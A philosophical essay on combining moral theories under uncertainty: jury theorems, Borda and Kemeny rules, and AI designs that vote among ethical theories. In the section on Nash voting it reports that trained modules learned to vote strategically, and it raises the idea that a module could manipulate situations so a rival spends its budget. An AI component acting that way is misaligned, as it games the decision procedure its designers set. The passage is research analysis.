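A jury theorem is about people who judge the same question separately and sometimes get it wrong. Moral theories might be like those people, or they might be like the possible answers to the question. If exactly one of Julia's theories is true, they are rival hypotheses, and her credence in each is the probability that it is true. But perhaps none of them is exactly true, and each is a rough guide to right and wrong, as Newton's mechanics is a rough guide to how objects move. In that case each theory gives the right answer some proportion of the time, as a juror does.

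MacAskill and colleagues treat moral theories as hypotheses. They defend the Borda rule by appealing to cases and formal conditions, and no prominent defender of voting among theories seems to rely on a jury theorem. But a jury theorem can show that many weak judgements together give near-certainty, so it would greatly strengthen the case for voting if moral theories met its assumptions.

### Credence is not reliability

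Suppose a person has credence 0.01 in each of 100 theories. Sixty of them rank X above Y, and the other 40 rank Y above X. X is better if the true theory is one of the 60, so the probability that X is better is 60 × 0.01 = 0.6.

Now suppose that X and Y are initially equally likely to be the better option, and that 100 independent jurors, each right 60% of the time, vote 60 to 40 for X. The 40 votes for Y cancel 40 of the votes for X, and each of the remaining 20 multiplies the odds that X is better by 1.5. The odds are then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.9997. If 1,000 jurors split 600 to 400, the odds would exceed 10³⁵ to 1. But if 1,000 theories each had credence 0.001 and 600 of them favoured X, the probability that X is better would still be 0.6.

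A juror's vote is evidence because it depends on the truth. If she votes for X with probability 0.6 when X is better and 0.4 when Y is better, her vote for X multiplies the odds that X is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Utilitarianism ranks conviction above a retrial in Julia's case whether or not conviction is better. Once Julia knows this, the corresponding ratio is 1, so the ranking doesn't change the odds that conviction is better.

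Working out what a theory implies can still tell a person a little. Suppose she has worked out what 99 of her 100 theories imply, and 59 of them favour X. She thinks the last is equally likely to favour either option. Her probability that X is better is 0.595, and it rises only to 0.6 if she discovers that the last theory also favours X. By contrast, a hundredth juror's vote for X would multiply the odds that X is better by 1.5, however the other jurors had voted.

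Treating credences as rates of success can reverse the right answer. The best weight for an independent juror's vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the juror's competence. If Julia used her credences in place of p, every theory would have a negative weight, because she has credence below 1/2 in each: −0.62 for the utilitarian theory, −0.66 for the common-sense theory and −0.80 for the deontological one. Only the utilitarian theory ranks conviction above a retrial, so conviction would win by −0.62 to −1.46, although Julia has credence 0.65 that a retrial is better.

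### Choosing a rule by its expected mistakes

A voting rule can have an epistemic justification without any jury theorem, if it minimises the mistakes that a person should expect to make given her credences. The Borda rule has a justification of this kind. Assume that exactly one of Julia's theories is true and that her credences sum to 1. She doesn't know how many of her options are truly worse than a retrial and how many are truly better, but she knows what these numbers would be if a particular theory were true. The first minus the second would be the retrial's Borda score on that theory. The expected value of the difference, for any option A, is therefore

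C(T₁) × Borda₁(A) + C(T₂) × Borda₂(A) + …

This is the definition of the credence-weighted Borda score. For a retrial, the expected number of worse options is 1.34 and the expected number of better ones is 0.66, so the score is 0.68, as before.

The identity does not assume that voters are independent, or that there are voters at all. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) similarly considers a single decision-maker who has a probability distribution over possible orderings but no information about the strength of preferences. Moral uncertainty is one of his applications. On this interpretation, he notes, combining rankings is a matter of rational decision-making, not ethics or political philosophy. Applying the approach to an election requires a further moral idea, such as that a fair choice is one a person would make without knowing which voter she was. Nehring reverses the usual comparison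 by explaining voting among people in terms of one person's uncertainty.

Other rules minimise other mistakes. Suppose someone divides her credence among five merely ordinal theories.

| Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | A, B, C |
| 0.10 | A, C, B |
| 0.22 | B, C, A |
| 0.08 | C, A, B |
| 0.30 | C, B, A |

Her options then have the following prospects.

| Option | Chance of being best | Chance of being worst | Credence-weighted Borda score |
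|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A has the greatest chance of being best, so My Favourite Option selects it. That is the right rule for someone who regards every choice except the best as equally bad. The Borda rule selects C. B is the Condorcet winner, since it has a 0.52 chance of being better than A and the same chance of being better than C. B is also the least likely to be the worst.

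The Kemeny rule also puts B first. In the jury setting, it estimates which ranking is most likely to be correct, given a model of how voters make mistakes. When theories are hypotheses, the weights are already probabilities, so the rule has a different meaning. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) defines the "ranking risk" of a proposed ranking as its expected distance from a ranking drawn at random. The Kemeny rule measures distance by counting the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders. If the chance of drawing each ranking is the person's credence in it, the rule minimises the expected number of pairs that she puts in the wrong order. In the example, the ranking B, C, A has an expected 1.36 wrong pairs, compared with 1.40 for the Borda rule's ranking, C, B, A.

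Counting pairs is only one way to measure error in a ranking. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) lists several distances, including one inspired by the work of the psychologist Charles Spearman, which depends on how many places each option is from its correct position. If a ranking's error is the sum of the squares of those numbers, the Borda ranking C, B, A is more accurate than B, C, A, with an expected error of 3.60 rather than 3.68.

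Julia will give only one verdict, so she doesn't need a complete ranking. That is a reason to prefer Borda's standard to Kemeny's, which also counts mistakes about the order of options she won't choose. By choosing an option, she in effect ranks it above each alternative, and she is wrong about as many pairs as there are better options. In the example with five theories, the expected number of better options is 0.92 for C, 0.96 for B and 1.12 for A. When no theory has ties, the Borda winner always minimises this number.

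Even when votes are evidence about a correct answer, the best voting rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014) compares three rules under two closely related frameworks based on Condorcet's model of errors. The Kemeny rule does well on formal conditions but doesn't minimise the expected loss under either framework, while each of the other two rules minimises it under one of them.

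A person who adopts the Borda rule because of its expected accuracy must therefore think that each better option she passes over makes her choice worse by the same amount. In a jury, as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains, the case for the rule depends instead on how often voters rank the correct option in each position, which their past mistakes could reveal. No record of past mistakes could show that choosing the third-best option is twice as bad as choosing the second-best, and this claim has no meaning in a merely ordinal theory.

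MacAskill and colleagues say that someone who is risk-neutral about choiceworthiness should be risk-neutral about rankings. The identity also shows that this must mean being risk-neutral about the number of better options, as a person who follows the Borda rule is. That number does not measure moral value, and it depends on which alternatives happen to be available. One can make the number slightly less artificial by imagining that Julia picks one of the two alternatives to a retrial at random. The retrial has a 0.67 chance of being better than the alternative she picks, which is the highest such chance among her options. If options have sizes, as MacAskill and colleagues propose, the sizes determine how likely she is to pick each alternative.

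Decisions that are each likely to be right can still form a bad series, as in Gustafsson's objection to rules that avoid comparing stakes. The director of the research institute, who approved three studies one at a time, had a 2/3 chance of being right about each. She was also certain to make exactly two correct decisions and one mistake, because each theory opposed a different study. But on every theory, the mistake outweighed the two correct decisions.

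### When no theory is exactly true

Jury theorems have a better chance of applying if Julia thinks that all three of her theories are false but informative. The theories' rates of success, unlike her credences in them, can sum to more than 1, so all three could be right 70% of the time. Suppose that they are, that their errors are independent, and that before consulting them Julia thought a retrial and conviction equally likely to be the better option. Two theories favour a retrial and one favours conviction, so the probability that a retrial is better is 0.7. If Julia then discovered a fourth theory, just as reliable and independent, that also favoured a retrial, the probability would rise to 0.84. Under the hypothesis model, she could give a new theory credence only by lowering her credence in the others.

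She could also combine the two models. Suppose she has credence 0.2 in each of the three theories and 0.4 that the true theory is one nobody has formulated yet. The two theories that favour a retrial contribute 0.4 to the probability that it is better. If their agreement makes her 70% confident that the unknown theory would also favour a retrial, that adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, for a total of 0.68. The total could not exceed 0.8, however strong the evidence about the unknown theory, because she would still have credence 0.2 in the utilitarian theory.

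To use either version, Julia needs to know how reliable her theories are. A theory always gives the same answer to the same question, so its reliability has to be the proportion of questions in some range that it answers correctly. That proportion depends on the range chosen. Utilitarianism might be right about 90% of questions in public health and 30% of questions about punishment. Over an equal mixture of the two, it would be right 60% of the time, but Julia's question is about punishment. If 30% were the correct figure, she should treat the theory's support for conviction as evidence against conviction.

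A doctor's record shows how many of her patients recovered. The closest thing a moral theory has to such a record is how well it fits judgements that people hold very confidently, such as that slavery is wrong. But philosophers often build theories to fit these judgements. MacAskill and colleagues say that many non-consequentialist theories are meant to fit common-sense intuition closely. Such a theory would do well on familiar cases even if it were unreliable on others. Plausible theories also tend to agree about the clearest cases, so these cases do little to show which theory to trust when the theories disagree.

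Another method estimates reliability from the answers themselves. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) studies how to weight voters by an estimate of how often each is wrong, and Grofman and colleagues' method for grading an exam without an answer key gives higher marks for agreeing with the majority. Grading moral theories by their agreement with the majority could give the least reliable ones the highest marks. Suppose three of five theories are forms of consequentialism that always agree on some range of yes-or-no questions and are right 60% of the time. The other two are each right 80% of the time, independently of the rest. The three consequentialist theories are always in the majority, while each of the others agrees with it only 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2).

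The size of a majority doesn't show whether the theories are reliable. If 60 of 100 theories favour X over Y, the theories might be right 60% of the time, in which case X is probably better, or wrong 60% of the time, in which case Y probably is. One can often rule out the second possibility for people by pointing to what they know about the subject, but for theories one would need a reason to believe that they do better than chance on the kind of question at issue.

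### Related theories and their shared errors

Even theories with a good success rate may not err independently. Two versions of utilitarianism share most of their assumptions, and theories from different traditions may rest on the same intuitions about cases. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a subtler source of dependence, which is that one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, for example, jurors tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent. Moral theories could be dependent in the same way if, for instance, they were all more reliable about harm to identifiable people than about some less visible kind of wrong.

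A jury theorem can hold even when voters are not independent. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2016) shows that a suitable rule still finds the correct answer in a very large group, provided that the average correlation between voters becomes small as the group grows. This can happen in a large society, where most people have little influence on one another. Moral theories are more likely to form a few large families. Suppose there are three families of equal size, the members of each family always agree, and the families err independently. The average correlation between two theories then approaches 1/3, not zero, as the families grow. If each family is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time however large the families are, and only adding new families would improve on this.

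Splitting a theory into variants therefore adds no evidence by itself. Under the hypothesis model, it doesn't change the result either. If Julia divides her credence of 0.35 in utilitarianism among three variants that all favour conviction, the probability that a retrial is better is still 0.65. Under the witness model, splitting can reverse the result. If each of her original theories is right 60% of the time and she treats them as independent, the vote is two to one for a retrial, with odds of 1.5 to 1. If she counts the three utilitarian variants as separate witnesses, the vote is three to two for conviction, with odds of 1.5 to 1 the other way, even though she has learned nothing about Smith or morality.

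Julia could count each family as a single witness, as Shapley and Grofman suggest for voters who err together. But variants of a theory sometimes differ enough to be slightly independent. Suppose two variants are each right 70% of the time, and both favour X. If they always share their errors, the probability that X is better is 0.70. If they err independently, it is about 0.84. If they follow a shared assumption half the time and are independent the other half, it is about 0.75. To choose among these figures, Julia would have to know how often the variants are wrong together, which is even harder to establish without known answers than how often each is wrong. Philosophers also don't produce variants at random. They may develop many versions of a theory because it is popular, or because they are trying to fix a serious problem with it.

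### Asking moral experts

Moral philosophers can be witnesses even if moral theories can't. They read arguments and think about cases, and each can make mistakes that the others don't. If Julia asked 100 of them whether she should order a retrial, and they were as reliable and independent as the jurors in the first example, a 60 to 40 split would justify the same confidence of 0.9997. Real philosophers share teachers and textbooks, so the right figure would be lower.

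Two philosophers who accept the same theory can count as two witnesses, but two copies of the theory cannot. Suppose Julia has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and asks three experts which is true. Each has a 60% chance of identifying the true one, they judge independently, and all three choose the first. The odds in its favour become 1.5³, or 3.375 to 1, so her credence in it should rise to about 0.77. That higher credence already changes how much weight she should give the theory when she decides what to do, so giving it extra weight because three experts accept it would count their testimony twice.

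Jury theorems could therefore help to set Julia's credences, as long as the experts are better than chance. Schamberger argues in *The Metaethical Dilemma of Epistemic Democracy* that voters in a democracy may not meet this condition. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, he doubts that voters are on average more than 50% likely to identify the correct alternative. If the facts depend on conventions or on the views of the majority, he thinks we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. Experts may do better than the public, but on any yes-or-no question that divides them evenly, exactly half of them are right. They may therefore be no better than chance on the controversial moral questions that lead people to consult them.

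### Credence in values instead of theories

In 2020 the philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed a method that doesn't require voters or theories. A person divides her credence among hypotheses about the real values of her options, meaning the values that the correct moral theory would assign, whichever theory that is. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value. Because her hypotheses are all about the same quantity, she doesn't have to compare the units of different theories.

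Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that the method works for someone who already has credences of this kind, but asks how those credences could be justified. He imagines Extani, who is unsure whether it is permissible to eat fish because he doesn't know whether to side with the philosophers W. D. Ross or Peter Singer. Extani finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising one value function, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximising another. He can now ignore their theories and consider only the two functions. But he has no reason to believe that a unit on Singer's function is worth the same as a unit on Ross's, so averaging them would be arbitrary.

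Aboodi thinks this problem is typical when moral uncertainty comes from trusting experts or from disagreement with peers. Julia could therefore learn from a poll of philosophers how likely each view is to be true without learning how to compare what is at stake under each.

The situation is different when a person's uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. Aboodi's second character, Inti, wants to eat a fish. Her intuition is that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this is a prejudice. She first supposes that the intuition is correct, sets a morally neutral act at 0 and eating the fish at 1, and judges that avoiding it would be worth −1. Then she supposes that the intuition is mistaken and keeps the same unit. Missing a meal she craves is just as bad as before, so avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is now worth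 −6.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Eat | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal suffering is negligible | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering | 0.5 | −6 | −1 |
| **Expected value** | | **−2.5** | **−1** |

Inti should avoid the fish. Aboodi argues that her comparison between the hypotheses is justified because Inti built both herself and used one unit throughout. He claims only that some people's intuitions would support each step, not that everyone with conflicting intuitions could do this.

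Unlike a vote, her answer depends on the stakes. If her credence that animal suffering is negligible were 0.6, a majority of her credence would favour eating, and so would the Borda rule. But eating would have an expected value of −1.8, still worse than −1. She should eat the fish only if that credence is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Aboodi points out that Inti's comparisons would be just as well justified if she thought of each hypothesis as a moral theory, because they would come from the same intuitions and the same unit. Avoiding theories is therefore not what makes Carr's method work, and he suspects that the method may be usable only by people who could also justify comparing theories directly. If so, it doesn't solve the problem for Extani, but it shows where a solution might come from. A person should look for a common unit in her own judgements before she treats her moral views as voters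 with nothing in common.

Julia could try this by using one death in the riot as her unit. For each of her conflicting views, she could ask how many such deaths would be as bad as convicting an innocent man, and how much a retrial would be worth on the same scale. If she can answer, she can calculate expected values and doesn't need the Borda rule. But she may find that she can only rank the three verdicts on each view. Aboodi, following Carr, assumes that numerical judgements of value make sense in principle, but on a merely ordinal theory they don't. Julia would then still have to decide which kinds of mistake about a ranking matter most.

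## AI systems that take votes among ethical theories

Julia can think about her case for as long as she likes and change her method if the result looks wrong. But someone who designs a machine to act under moral uncertainty has to choose the method beforehand, and the machine will then apply it to cases that nobody has examined. Kyle Bogosian discussed this problem in 2017 but gave no algorithms. Ecoffet and Lehman supplied some in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021; preprint 2020) and tested them in simple simulated worlds.

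### Moral uncertainty in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness function for each moral theory. Their test worlds are small grids based on the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for X people, where X is between 1 and 10. The agent can divert it by standing on a switch, but it will then hit one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes.

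| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 |

If there are five people on the track and the agent has credence 0.5 in each theory, diverting averages −1 and doing nothing averages −2.5, so the agent should divert. But nothing in the deontological theory sets the value of causing harm at −1 rather than −10. At −10, diverting averages −5.5 and doing nothing still averages −2.5, so the agent should do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and found that the choice of scale strongly affected the agents' behavior.

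"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" bases its solution on a principle of *Proportional Say*, another name for equal say, on which a theory's influence should depend on the credence in it and not on the scale of the values it assigns. The paper treats a credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours a theory, and concludes that the agent should use a voting system. To avoid a dictatorship under Arrow's theorem, it looks for rules that violate Pareto or independence in the least harmful way.

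Ecoffet and Lehman reject dictatorship because it "cannot reasonably be called a voting system". Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the agent needs a voting system. The argument for voting rests on two other claims, that some theories have no common scale and that credence alone should determine influence when there is none. Ecoffet and Lehman call the first claim a key assumption. They mention the alternative that a common scale exists but is hard to find, in which case researchers might work it out from the judgements of human experts. The second claim faces the familiar problem that influence can be measured in several ways. They acknowledge this, and present several algorithms with different faults instead of defending one. They don't argue that theories deserve fairness or that a vote among them is likely to find the truth.

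A lottery weighted by credence would also give theories proportional influence, but Ecoffet and Lehman think it is too dangerous. If a theory with credence 0.001 favours pressing a button that shuts down the internet forever, an agent that picks a theory by this lottery for each decision has a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 decisions.

### Modules that vote tactically

The first of their two main methods is *Nash voting*. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and is different from the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has its own neural network, or module, with a fixed budget of votes for each episode. At every step, the modules cast votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights each module's votes by its credence in that module's theory and takes the action with the highest total.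 Training rewards each module for results that are good according to its theory.

When an episode contains a single trolley problem, each module learns to cast all its votes for its preferred action, so the theory with more credence always wins, whether the trolley would hit two people or ten. When an episode contains two trolley problems and the stakes of the second are unknown, the agent becomes somewhat more sensitive to the stakes, because a module can save votes for a more important decision.

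A second test adds an intermediate option. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large and the credences are similar, diverting looks like a good compromise, but Nash voting never selects it, apart from minor artefacts. The utilitarian module gets a better result by putting all its votes on pushing the man, even though diverting is nearly as good according to its theory.

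This is strategic voting. MacAskill and colleagues could ignore it because a moral theory can't misreport its own ranking, but a module trained to win can. In a further experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the modules without a fixed opponent, sometimes using an "altered" deontology with different preferences. When the original utilitarian and deontological modules then faced each other, the agent sometimes chose the compromise, which suggests that strategic voting had been part of the problem. They also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a module might learn to steer the agent into situations where a lot is at stake on a rival theory, so that the rival's module uses up its budget.

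The Borda rule's weakness against strategic voting would therefore matter again if designers trained modules to win Borda votes. The simplest remedy is to calculate the votes from each theory's evaluations, so that modules cannot choose them. Ecoffet and Lehman's other main method, a form of variance voting, does this. It estimates the total choiceworthiness that will follow from each available action according to each theory, then rescales the estimates to give each theory equal variance.

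The estimates have to account for the fact that no theory controls what the agent does next. In one of the test worlds, the agent can push the large man only after lying to a guard. If the utilitarian estimate were calculated as if the agent would then push him, it would favour the lie. But the combined vote might go against pushing, and the agent would have lied for nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by basing each estimate on what the combined policy does.

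### How averaging the variance changes the result

In the philosophical version of variance voting, the theory with more credence always wins a choice between two options. That isn't always true in Ecoffet and Lehman's version, because they average the variance over all the situations the agent encounters. A dilemma with ten people on the track then counts as unusually important on the utilitarian theory.

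In a simplified case where each episode has one decision and the number of people on the track (X) is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10, an agent diverts the trolley away from ten people when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.37. With two people on the track, its credence has to be above 0.84.

Averaging also deals with the pair of choices in which variance voting selected A and D, although both theories ranked B and E together higher. Averaging the variance over both choices keeps the two theories on the same relative scale, so the agent picks B and E. For a given set of credences, Ecoffet and Lehman's method amounts to maximising expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate between theories. This is close to the consistent but partly arbitrary method that Gustafsson thought might be the best available.

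The arbitrariness comes from the training environment. If X ranged from 1 to 100 during training instead of 1 to 10, a dilemma with ten people would no longer seem unusually important, and the agent would need a credence of 0.86 in utilitarianism to divert the trolley. Two agents with the same theories and credences could therefore act differently in the same dilemma because one had trained on larger disasters.

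An option that nobody would choose can have a similar effect. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. With ten people on the track and variance measured over only the available options, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of 0.77 to divert the trolley, up from 0.5. The doomsday action widens the range of utilitarian values so much that the difference between one death and ten becomes small by comparison. It would not change the Borda rule's choice, because an option ranked last by both theories adds one point to every other option's score.

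These experiments are good evidence about how the rules behave but weaker evidence about whether the rules make an agent more ethical, since the only standard of success is what Ecoffet and Lehman find reasonable in a few trolley problems. The experiments also used only one training run for each variant, and Nash voting was often unstable.

### Later designs

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system that combines moral theories to judge written descriptions of actions. They trained three language models on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Following Bogosian, they divided each model's scores by their standard deviation and added the results. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, but for theories without a common unit it is variance voting. They gave the theories equal credence because a survey of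 philosophers had found roughly equal support for consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%).

On a test of everyday moral judgements, the combined system matched the human labels 82.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the utilitarian model alone, 71.5% for the deontological model and 77.1% for the virtue model. One would expect this improvement from combining three imperfect sources of evidence whose errors partly cancel out. If the models' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have matched the labels 84.5% of the time.

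The result doesn't show that combining theories is a good response to moral uncertainty, because the test measured agreement with common sense on uncontroversial cases. Takeshita and colleagues say that a model based on a theory shouldn't match common sense perfectly. The training data are also only loosely related to the theories. The people who labelled the utilitarian examples, for instance, considered the wellbeing of the person described, not of everyone affected. The deontological score is the model's estimate of how likely an act is to be permissible, not of how strongly deontology favours it.

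Three philosophy doctoral students also compared the system with Delphi, a model trained directly on common-sense judgements. They agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of cases and with Delphi on 13, a difference too small to show that either is better. All three thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, try to stop theories with little credence from dominating decisions. They imagine a firefighting robot called FROBO that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one person in the right room. The left room has four residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The utilitarian theory favours the left room, where FROBO would save two people on average, and the deontological theory requires it to help the person it can see.

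| Option | Utilitarian (credence 0.99) | Deontological (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness sends FROBO to the right because of a theory in which FROBO has credence 0.01. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule always allows a theory to dominate in this way, however small the credence in it. They propose discarding the most extreme evaluations before averaging, or using the credence-weighted median. Either method can send FROBO to the left.

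The drawback of the median rule is that any theory with credence above 0.5 determines every decision. A rival theory with credence 0.49 would have no influence even if it implied that an act was an atrocity. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

Their objection to fanaticism also depends on what a credence is. They assume that the theories' numbers are fully comparable. If the credence of 0.01 is the probability that the deontological theory is true, then according to the table, entering the left room carries a 1% risk of something very bad, and it may be right to avoid that risk. But they define credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory, and they say that fanaticism undermines the "democratic" motivation for including several perspectives. On that definition, the robot lets 1% of the public overrule the other 99%, who have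 reason to object.

Other designs don't use votes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that represents the situation in each theory's own terms and chooses between plans using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Roughly, this means checking whether one could defend a decision in hindsight under each of its possible outcomes. The paper applies the method to deciding whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

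### Language models as advocates for theories

Recent work with language models has focused on making a model argue from a given theory. *MoralReason* (2025) trains models on 680 ambiguous scenarios, with sample reasoning in utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical terms, to apply an assigned framework to new cases. Such training could supply the modules for a vote, but it doesn't determine how much weight each module should have.

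*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system in which the designer chooses an ethical framework for the adjudicator. This makes the moral assumption easy to see, but a designer who chooses a utilitarian adjudicator has already settled the question that a vote among theories was supposed to leave open.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that argues moral dilemmas from assigned frameworks and judges its own arguments in a tournament. Training rewards the arguments that the model rates highly. The paper concludes that a model's decisions can become more consistent without its moral judgement improving. In this kind of tournament, unlike in a credence-weighted vote, a persuasive argument for an implausible theory can win.

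Consistency is still worth checking, because a supposedly Kantian module that changes its vote when someone rephrases the question can't be a reliable guide to what Kant's ethics implies. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model applies an ethical stance in the same way when a prompt's wording changes but the moral conflict stays the same.

### Combining values, people and possibilities

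In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish three tasks that designers often treat as one. *Value aggregation* combines the considerations that bear on an option into an overall evaluation. *Social aggregation* combines the judgements or preferences of different people. *Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across the ways the world might be and the moral theories that might be true.

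Their example is a content-moderation system that has to decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. Even someone with no moral doubts would have to weigh the child's dignity against the picture's historical importance, which is value aggregation. Polling the system's users would be social aggregation, and considering several theories about how much dignity matters would be uncertainty aggregation. The same number would mean something different in each of these three kinds of aggregation.

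| What the system combines | What a weight of 0.6 means | What the other 0.4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Values | How much one consideration matters | The other consideration also matters, and overriding it is a real loss |
| People | 60% of people hold a view | The other 40% also exist, and may object |
| Moral theories | One theory is 60% likely to be true | The other theory's verdict is correct only if that theory is true |

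Baum and Slavkovik define uncertainty aggregation as an expected value, which requires the theories to share a scale. A vote among theories is an attempt to aggregate under uncertainty using a method from social aggregation.

An experiment on social aggregation shows why it matters to keep the tasks separate. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the "best compromise" between health policies that affected three groups of equal size. In one example, a policy cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others, while another policy saves every group $51. The first policy has the higher total savings ($203 against $153), but the second has the higher Nash product, which is the groups' savings multiplied together (132,651 against 10,201). When the total and the Nash product favored different policies, participants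 strongly preferred the one with the higher Nash product.

This is not evidence for using the Nash product among moral theories. The group that saves only $1 is made up of real people, who are worse off so that others can save more. If the three groups were instead three equally probable theories with a common unit, the first policy would have a two-thirds chance of being worth 101 and a one-third chance of being worth 1. Someone might still prefer a guaranteed 51, but only out of caution.

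### When the weights come from people

The procedural justification for voting is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This applies to a system that combines people's moral views, and it can also apply to one that combines moral theories if the credences come from a poll. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could set credences by surveying stakeholders. FROBO's weights likewise represent public support.

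A poll on which ethical theory people favour could serve as evidence about which theory is true, or as a way of giving people a share in the decision. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour one theory over another. If the poll is meant to give people a share in the decision, that theory gets a weight of 0.6. If the poll is meant as evidence, the same result could justify near-certainty in the theory, provided the people judged independently and fairly reliably. Designers therefore have to decide what the poll is for before they can choose a weight.

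If the poll is meant to give people a say, fairness is again a reason for anonymity and non-dictatorship. Strategic behaviour is also possible again, since someone who leans slightly towards utilitarianism could claim to be certain of it to increase its weight.

Letting theories vote on people's behalf can also misrepresent those people. Suppose 60 of 100 residents call themselves utilitarians in a poll, but 20 of them, along with the other 40 residents, reject what utilitarianism implies about a particular emergency. A vote among theories, weighted by the poll, would support the utilitarian option 60 to 40, while a direct vote among residents would reject it 60 to 40. If the aim is to respect people's views about emergencies, it would be better to ask for those views directly.

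Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation still requires hard moral choices about who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure their views and which rule to use. Some matters may not be suitable for a collective decision. For example, if a user objects to nudity and wants her own phone to block it, polling other users about what she should see would violate her autonomy.

### Consequences for design

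Designers should first define the weights they give to theories. Ecoffet and Lehman define a credence as a degree of belief, while Szabo and colleagues define it as public support. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adds a third consideration, how well a machine can apply a theory with limited time and computing power. Predicting consequences takes a lot of both, especially when there are many possible actions or other agents. The paper therefore argues that FROBO should prioritize deontology even if most people prefer utilitarianism.

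It may be sensible to give utilitarianism less influence over a robot in a burning building, because the robot's calculation of what the theory recommends may be unreliable. This doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true. A designer who records probability, reliability and public support as separate numbers can restore the theory's influence when a faster computer becomes available. If a single weight covers all three, nobody can tell which new information should change it.

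Splitting a theory into variants should not give it more influence, but it does in one voting scheme that Ecoffet and Lehman describe. Each theory has a budget equal to its credence, and the strength of its vote is the square root of what it spends. With credence 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism, the votes are 0.63 and 0.77 if each theory spends its whole budget, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer then splits deontology into two versions with credence 0.2 each, their combined vote is 0.89 and deontology wins, although both versions give the same verdict as the original. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. Designers need to take the same care with language models, which can produce a dozen versions of Kantian ethics in a few seconds.

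When a single language model applies every theory, the verdicts are also likely to share mistakes. If a model that applies three theories gets the facts wrong in 10% of cases, all three verdicts rest on the same error in those cases. If three separate models each made such errors independently in 10% of cases, at least two would be wrong together in only 2.8% of cases. Different models trained on similar data would probably fall somewhere in between. Unanimity among theories is normally a strong reason for confidence, but not if they seem to agree only because one model got the facts wrong.

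A company should not describe a vote among theories as democratic, because a system can take that vote without anyone having consulted the people the decision affects. Even if the weights come from a survey, the designer still chooses the theories, the wording of the questions and the voting rule, and the people affected may have had no chance to object to those choices.

### Voting as a default

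The case for using votes in AI systems is mainly practical. If designers can justify a common scale, they should maximise expected choiceworthiness, and Ecoffet and Lehman combine comparable theories in this way before taking a vote. If designers can't justify one, an average depends on whatever numbers they happened to pick. A ranking is usually easier to check than a number, and a rule that ignores the size of the numbers limits the damage from a faulty module. If FROBO's −10,000 were a programming error, for example, it would not affect a Borda vote as long as the order of the options was correct. Votes also make credences easier to revise. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their modules under many different credences so that a designer could change the credences later without retraining.

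An AI system could take the vote among ethical theories under several defensible voting rules, act only if the results agree, and otherwise ask a person to decide. This would be slow in an emergency, but it would prevent an arbitrary choice of voting rule from deciding a serious matter without anyone noticing.

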